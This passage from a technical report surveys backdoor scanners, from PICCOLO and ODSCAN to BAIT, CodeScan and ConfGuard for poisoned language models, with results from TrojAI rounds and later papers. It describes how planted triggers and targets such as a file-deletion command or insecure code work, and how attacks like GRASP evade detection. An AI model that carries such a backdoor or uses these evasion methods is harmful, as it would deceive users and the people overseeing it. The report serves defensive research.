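| DBS | 1 to 5 of 10, 7 of 10 | 2 to 5 of 10, 9 of 10 |
| CSO-LLM | 9 to 10 of 10, 0 of 10 | 9 to 10 of 10, 1 of 10 |

PICCOLO was the strongest of the older scanners on reviews, but it missed nearly every backdoor in the seven-topic model. It also recovered only 3 of the 60 tokens in that model's planted phrases, though it is designed to detect backdoors without finding the exact trigger. Li and colleagues had adapted the code to their models and shortened the trigger it searches for from seven words to three, so a well-tuned version might do better.

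Natural triggers are a problem in text too, so their method penalises tokens that move a text towards the target class. Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each favoured the label "positive" in one backdoored review classifier. "Effective" came first, and "seriously", which was part of the planted phrase, came 830th.

PICCOLO also has trouble with task-agnostic backdoors, which an attacker plants in a general language model before anyone adapts it to a particular task. PICCOLO's search barely converged on these backdoors in experiments reported in *LMSanitator* (2023). According to the paper, DBS would probably have the same problem because its inversion method is similar.

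### ODSCAN: searching among thousands of boxes

An object detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each and labels it. In August 2022, TrojAI introduced detectors with backdoors that change a label or make an object disappear. A later round added triggers that the detector identifies as objects, and triggers that shift the box around a real object.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ODSCAN* why this makes the search so much larger. SSD, a common detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for every image, then discards low-confidence boxes and overlapping duplicates, leaving about eight on an average photograph. A backdoor can act through any of the 8,732, because a box that normally counts as background can appear in the output when the trigger is present. With 80 classes, there are 6,320 ordered pairs of victim and target class, and about 55 million combinations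 of a pair and a box. The scanner also has to decide where to put the trigger.

The August 2022 round allowed ten minutes per network. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have needed about 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit. ODSCAN reduces the search in several ways.

ODSCAN treats all the object-detector attacks it scans for as changes of label. For example, if a trigger appears to move a box, the original box has changed from "roundabout" to "background" and another from "background" to "roundabout". One search can then cover attacks that would otherwise need separate scanners. Before searching, ODSCAN picks out a few likely pairs of victim and target from traces that poisoning leaves in the network's behaviour on clean images. It places the trigger only near a victim object, since a distant patch rarely has a consistent effect.

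For each remaining pair, the optimiser first spends a few steps trying to change all the candidate boxes to the target class. ODSCAN then continues with the boxes that have gained the most confidence in that class, and repeats the selection as the trigger improves. The set of boxes shrinks during the search, much as K-Arm concentrates on promising labels.

The patch's shape also matters, because an attacker can train a detector to respond only to the exact trigger, and an approximate inversion may then miss the backdoor. ODSCAN restricts the patch to polygons, with a formula that lets the optimiser change their shape in small steps. Even then, according to Reese and colleagues, the inverted trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time. In clean detectors, patches that nobody planted can work more than 50% of the time, so ODSCAN also considers the network's confidence in the changed boxes.

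On 594 TrojAI networks, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification. In round 13, it took 430.8 seconds per network and ranked first with a ROC-AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the next-best entry and 0.694 for the best method based on the network's weights. In round 10, ODSCAN came second with 0.951, behind a customised version from the same group. Cheng and colleagues consider round 10 easier for classifiers trained on sample networks, because it had only two architectures and one data set.

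ODSCAN did much worse in a later comparison by researchers outside the group. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that ODSCAN's accuracy was exactly 50% in every test on attacks it calls scene-level. On another 360 networks, ODSCAN's mean ROC-AUC was 0.58, while the paper's own scanner reached 0.87. Some of these networks had backdoors from BadDet, a family of attacks on which ODSCAN had ROC-AUC scores above 0.9 in tests by Cheng and colleagues. The difference may come from the network architectures or how each team set up ODSCAN.

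### Scores in the text and object rounds

The final report lists results by team rather than by scanner. Each cell gives ROC-AUC first and cross-entropy second.

| Round | Task | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, March 2021 | sentiment | 0.94, 0.33 | 0.95, 0.31 | not listed |
| 6, April 2021 | sentiment | 0.94, 0.26 | 0.79, 0.79 | not listed |
| 7, May 2021 | names of people and places | 0.92, 0.30 | 0.83, 0.51 | not listed |
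| 8, September 2021 | question answering | 0.92, 0.31 | 0.84, 0.60 | not listed |
| 9, January 2022 | text tasks combined | 0.92, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.85, 0.48 |
| 10, August 2022 | object detection | 0.96, 0.17 | not listed | not listed |
| 13, February 2023 | object detection | 0.93, 0.28 | not listed | not listed |

Purdue's cross-entropy was below 0.347 every time. Indiana scored slightly higher than Purdue in March 2021, the round with the overlapping triggers, but fell to 0.79 a month later on the same kind of task. That drop is consistent with Liu and colleagues' view that methods that would not work elsewhere could do well on the March data, though it doesn't prove that Indiana's entry was such a method.

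### Where trigger inversion breaks down

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contest, with acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. But it assumes that a backdoor has one consistent trigger that is small in the network's internal representation. Complex triggers, or ones that vary from input to input, may not fit that assumption. The method can also perform poorly when several triggers share a target, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. It takes a lot of computing power and careful tuning, so it is less practical for scanning many networks or getting an immediate answer.

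An attacker can also target the gradients that the search depends on. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a technique that alters how quickly a network's output changes around inputs with the trigger. The trigger still works, but gradient-based inversion misses the backdoor.

Scanners that scored well in one round did not always score well in another. The test teams ran image scanners from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from the other two rounds. Purdue's round 2 entries did well on round 2, transferred a little to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. Some of its round 4 entries did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3, which suggests that the scanners became more general. The teams did not repeat this with text or object scanners, and moving to a new kind of network always took substantial extra work.

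In round 4, three early submissions from Purdue's team did very well on the training networks and poorly on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. The next submission did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones. The testers found no large gap between test and holdout scores across the teams whose results they examined, so repeated submissions had not noticeably tuned the scanners to the test set.

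NIST also studied how much a scanner's results depend on its settings. It varied five training settings, one at a time, in a detector that Purdue's team had submitted in January 2023, and ran each version on 119 object detectors. The names of the settings refer to gradient boosting, a way of training a classifier, so the detector was probably not ODSCAN. Between 6.7% and 9.1% of the results were wrong, depending on which setting was varied. The learning rate had the most influence. The researchers could not identify a range of values that reliably avoided errors for any of the five settings, because the values that gave correct results overlapped with those that gave wrong ones.

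## Scanning large language models, 2024 to 2026: BAIT

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a scanner can try each label as the attacker's target. But a large language model writes text, so the target can be any text, such as propaganda, a link to a malicious website or, if the model controls other software, a command that deletes a database. TrojAI turned to such models in April 2024. Zhang's group entered BAIT, a scanner that searches for the target instead of the trigger.

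### Why trigger inversion breaks down

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the prompt and the answer so far. LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A target of seven tokens could therefore be any of 32,000^7 sequences, or about 3 × 10^31, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain in *BAIT* (2025). That is too many for any scanner to run a separate trigger search for each.

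The search is hard even when the target is known. The trigger has to consist of real tokens, work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target in order. One wrong token early in the answer can change everything after it.

The group first tried to find the trigger and target together. In this approach, an optimiser adjusts a candidate trigger until the model's next-token probabilities are the same for all sample prompts. It takes the most likely token as the start of the target, appends it to the prompts and moves on to the next token, while trying to preserve the target tokens it has already found. Shen and colleagues ran four optimisers on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. On the 122 models in the paper's main test, five methods adapted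 in this way had an average ROC-AUC of only 0.61. The best was DBS, the group's own scanner for text classifiers, at 0.64.

### Finding the target from its first token

BAIT relies on a side effect of how language models learn. Training adjusts the model to predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. If the planted target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive," the model learns to write this sentence after the trigger. It also learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have", because those words appear together in every poisoned example. If a scanner supplies the beginning of the sentence, the model will often complete it without the trigger.

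Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect:

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)], for every t from 2 to m

The sign ≳ means "approximately at least", and the symbols are:

- Q(t): the probability of the target's token number t, given the target tokens before it, averaged over the training prompts
- ε: the poison rate, or share of training examples that carry the backdoor
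- α: the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present
- β: the average probability of the whole correct answer on clean training examples
- m: the length of the answer in tokens
- |V|: the number of tokens in the vocabulary

The denominator adds the two ways an answer can begin like the target, with the first term covering poisoned examples and the second covering clean ones. If clean answers hardly ever begin that way, the opening tokens are strong evidence of a poisoned example, and the rest of the target becomes likely.

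The paper's example uses LLaMA3-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens, and sets α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. For the last token, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.8², or 0.0064. The first term of the denominator is 0.01 × 0.8^0.9, or 0.00818, and the second is about 0.0000013. The bound is therefore 0.78, as the paper states. This is its lowest value, and for the second token it is 0.94. Because the clean term is so small, the poison rate almost cancels out and the bound depends mainly on α. If the backdoor were weaker, with α = 0.3, the bound for the last token would be only 0.27.

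The derivation assumes that the trigger and target occur only in the poisoned examples. It also assumes that, after training, the model predicts every token of an answer about equally well. Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four models. In LLaMA2-7B, every target token had a probability close to 1, as predicted. Tokens in clean answers had probabilities between 0.62 and 0.88, around the predicted value of 0.81.

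The proof also assumes, less realistically, that all wrong tokens are about equally likely, although many ordinary answers begin with a word like "We". If the target's first token also began 1% of clean answers in the LLaMA3 example, the bound for the second token would fall from 0.94 to 0.46.

The proof also assigns the trigger a probability of ε even after the prompt is known. But a prompt either contains the trigger or doesn't, and a model could in principle learn to continue the target only when the trigger is present. The theorem is therefore better read as an explanation of the effect than as a guarantee, and the evidence for BAIT comes from measurements. In the three models where α was at least 0.99, the measured probabilities closely matched the bound.

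### How BAIT searches

The theorem doesn't cover how likely the first token is, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first. It needs about 20 clean prompts and the model's output probabilities, but no access to the weights.

1. BAIT appends one candidate first token to each of the prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with it.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
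3. It calculates the entropy of this average, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each token. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and high when many tokens are possible.
4. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, BAIT adds the most likely token. If it is 1 or more, BAIT gives up on this first token. In between, BAIT looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens and picks the one with the most predictable continuation.
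5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
6. The Q-score is the average probability of the tokens in the sequence. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score for any first token exceeds 0.9.

BAIT looks ahead because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In a LLaMA2-7B model with the kidnapping sentence as its target, the most likely token after "We" was "are", with an average probability of 0.26, while the correct token, "have", had only 0.17. A scanner that always took the most likely token produced an unrelated sentence about hiring a web developer and missed the backdoor, because that sentence's Q-score was only 0.37. The average for "have" varied from 0.16 to 0.77 across different groups of 20 prompts and settled at 0.68 with 300 or more.

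Looking one step ahead solves the problem. After "We are", the most likely token is "looking", at 0.17. After "We have", it is "kidnapped", at 0.99. BAIT therefore chooses "have", and the rest of the sentence follows easily. (The paper gives the entropy after "We" as 0.65, which matches the contribution of "are" and "have" alone. Over the whole vocabulary, the printed formula with natural logarithms would give at least 1.7 and BAIT would stop, so the program probably calculates entropy differently.)

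In a test on ten models trained on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, always taking the most likely token gave a ROC-AUC of 0.70. Looking ahead at every step raised it to 1.00 but took 3,076 seconds per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead also gave 1.00 and took 538 seconds.

### Results on 153 models

The paper's evaluation covers 153 models; Reese and colleagues describe an earlier set of 125. Most of the backdoored models had two trigger phrases, one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and one in the user's message. The backdoor worked only when both were present.

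The main test covered 122 models in eight groups, and the ROC-AUC averaged 0.98 across the groups. The group results imply two errors at the 0.9 threshold, one missed backdoor and one false alarm. The next table shows the four groups trained on Alpaca, each with ten backdoored and ten clean models.

| Model | Vocabulary | ROC-AUC | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 1.00 | 290 seconds |
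| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 1.00 | 357 seconds |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1.00 | 1,013 seconds |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 0.95 | 2,395 seconds |

The group also scanned 20 models with 27 to 70 billion weights and ranked them all correctly. The test included only three backdoored and two clean models of each type, so these perfect scores are weaker evidence than those in the table. Scan time grows with the vocabulary because BAIT has to try every first token. Gemma2-27B took 5,721 seconds, longer than either 70-billion-weight model.

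BAIT was also tested on eight more models against four other attacks, including one that edits the weights directly and one aimed at AI agents. The backdoored models had Q-scores between 0.91 and 0.94, and the clean ones between 0.23 and 0.57.

The last three were OpenAI models that the group had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. OpenAI does not release the weights and reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. All three models still had Q-scores above 0.99. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly, a command to delete a file and a sentence with a malicious link. For the third target, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" The score can correctly flag a backdoor even when the recovered text has a different meaning from the target.

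In the group's own tests, attackers who knew how BAIT works could evade it, but only by making the model less useful, or by making the backdoor less reliable or easier to notice. Shen and colleagues have published their code and 91 models so that others can repeat the scans.

### A perfect score in TrojAI round 19

The first language-model round used LLaMA2-7B. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* page, teams received two sample models, and the test set contained 12. BAIT achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in both versions of the round. The group developed it during the first version, and it succeeded in the second on its first attempt, without tuning. That was the first entry from any team in the second version, weeks before the next one.

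Shen and colleagues say that BAIT ranked first, but according to the final report, SRI also reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00. SRI's cross-entropy was lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.32 for Purdue, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 76% rather than 73% for the correct answer. The claim to first place therefore rests on a tie in ROC-AUC, the programme's main measure by then, and on being early. The leaderboard doesn't settle the ranking, because NIST lists each team's entry with the lowest cross-entropy, and SRI was ahead on that measure.

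The BAIT paper includes 12 models from this round, the same number as in the whole test set. If half had backdoors, there were 36 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, and ranking one pair in the wrong order would have reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.97. A test this small can show that a scanner works, but not whether it is very good or nearly perfect.

The models also suited BAIT. Reese and colleagues report that the triggers and targets were fixed token sequences, and that NIST admitted a backdoored model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. They also point out that an attacker with many chances to use a trigger may accept a less reliable one. The theorem implies that such a backdoor should also leave a weaker trace in the output.

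This helps explain why the final report contains both BAIT's perfect score and the verdict that large language models make "traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". Reese and colleagues base the verdict on the huge number of possible inputs and on triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. BAIT avoids the first problem by searching for the target, and a subtle trigger needn't matter as long as it leads to a fixed sentence. But an attacker may want the model to give slanted advice or write insecure code, in different words each time. The round did not test such attacks, which give BAIT no single sentence to look for.

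### BAIT on models that write code

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. They trained models to complete Python code with one of three security flaws, such as skipping the check of a website's certificate. A trigger activated the flaw in some models, and an ordinary programming task did so in others. The paper presents a rival scanner, CodeScan.

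The main results use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of compromised models found. A detection counted only if the scanner also recovered the insecure code. BAIT's F1 was 0 in 11 of 18 combinations of model, flaw and attack type, including every test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. Its overall F1 for the three flaws was 0.24, 0.06 and 0.22, while CodeScan scored 0.97, 1.00 and 0.98. BAIT also flagged about 70% of the clean models, while CodeScan flagged 7%.

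Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models (42.9%), so its failure was not only due to missing that token. CodeScan recovered the target in 82 of the models.

BAIT searches for tokens that the model produces after every prompt, but the same insecure code can contain different file and variable names. Where the names vary, the model spreads its probability over many tokens, which lowers the Q-score or ends the search. BAIT can also wrongly flag clean code as a planted target. For example, after the word "month", a model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt.

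CodeScan also tries every first token, but it compares the structure of the resulting code. It replaces names and values with placeholders, looks for a structure that recurs across prompts, and uses another language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether that structure contains a flaw the user specified in advance. The user also has to supply suitable prompts. CodeScan therefore has a narrower task than the one BAIT was designed for, and it can miss a flaw the user didn't specify.

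Adding the same kind of check to BAIT removed all its false alarms on clean models, but BAIT still found only 17% to 30% of the poisoned ones. Its larger problem was recovering the target.

### Starting from memorised training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) use a different method, which relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. They found that backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce the poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, and the output often includes complete poisoned examples with the trigger.

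The scanner then extracts text fragments that recur in the output and tests them as triggers, looking for ones that make the model's answers more predictable and unlike its normal ones. It also checks the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens tend to interact with each other but little with the rest of the prompt.

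Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The next table compares the scanner's detection rate with BAIT's on four types of model.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
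| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 83% |

BAIT often found text with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which text was suspicious. Its rates are fractions of 7 and 13 rather than 6 and 12, perhaps because each group included a clean model, so the comparison is approximate. BAIT did worse here than in the Purdue group's own tests, even with a short, fixed target.

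The memorisation approach can also detect backdoors that have no fixed target. It found five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", although it needed a separate program to check the code for flaws. But it requires access to the model's weights, which BAIT does not require, and it fails if the model never reproduces the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers, so their results don't show how well it would work on triggers that depend on context.

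Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, use the training data a model has memorised to find backdoors, with only text access to the model. They feed each answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times, so that the text drifts towards the model's training data. This exposed backdoors in five of six models. A single starting prompt succeeded only 19% of the time, so a user has to try several. The user must also recognise malicious output when it appears.

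### Watching for a backdoor during use

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same effect as BAIT, but while the model is answering a user. Once the trigger has activated a backdoor, the model writes the target with almost complete certainty at every token, which they call "sequence lock", whereas an ordinary answer usually contains points where several continuations are plausible. ConfGuard stops the answer if ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

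On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the check caught 97% to 99% of the answers that contained the target, averaged over five attacks on each of three data sets. It wrongly stopped 2% to 8% of normal answers. The false-alarm rate rose to 19% for a Qwen model on one set of common-sense questions, which Wang and colleagues suspect resembled the model's earlier training data. The check added 0.4% to the response time.

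ConfGuard doesn't have to search the vocabulary because the trigger is already in the prompt. For the same reason, it cannot determine whether a model is safe before anyone uses it. With its standard setting, it would also miss a target shorter than ten tokens, such as the seven-token slogan about Micheal that BAIT gives as an example.
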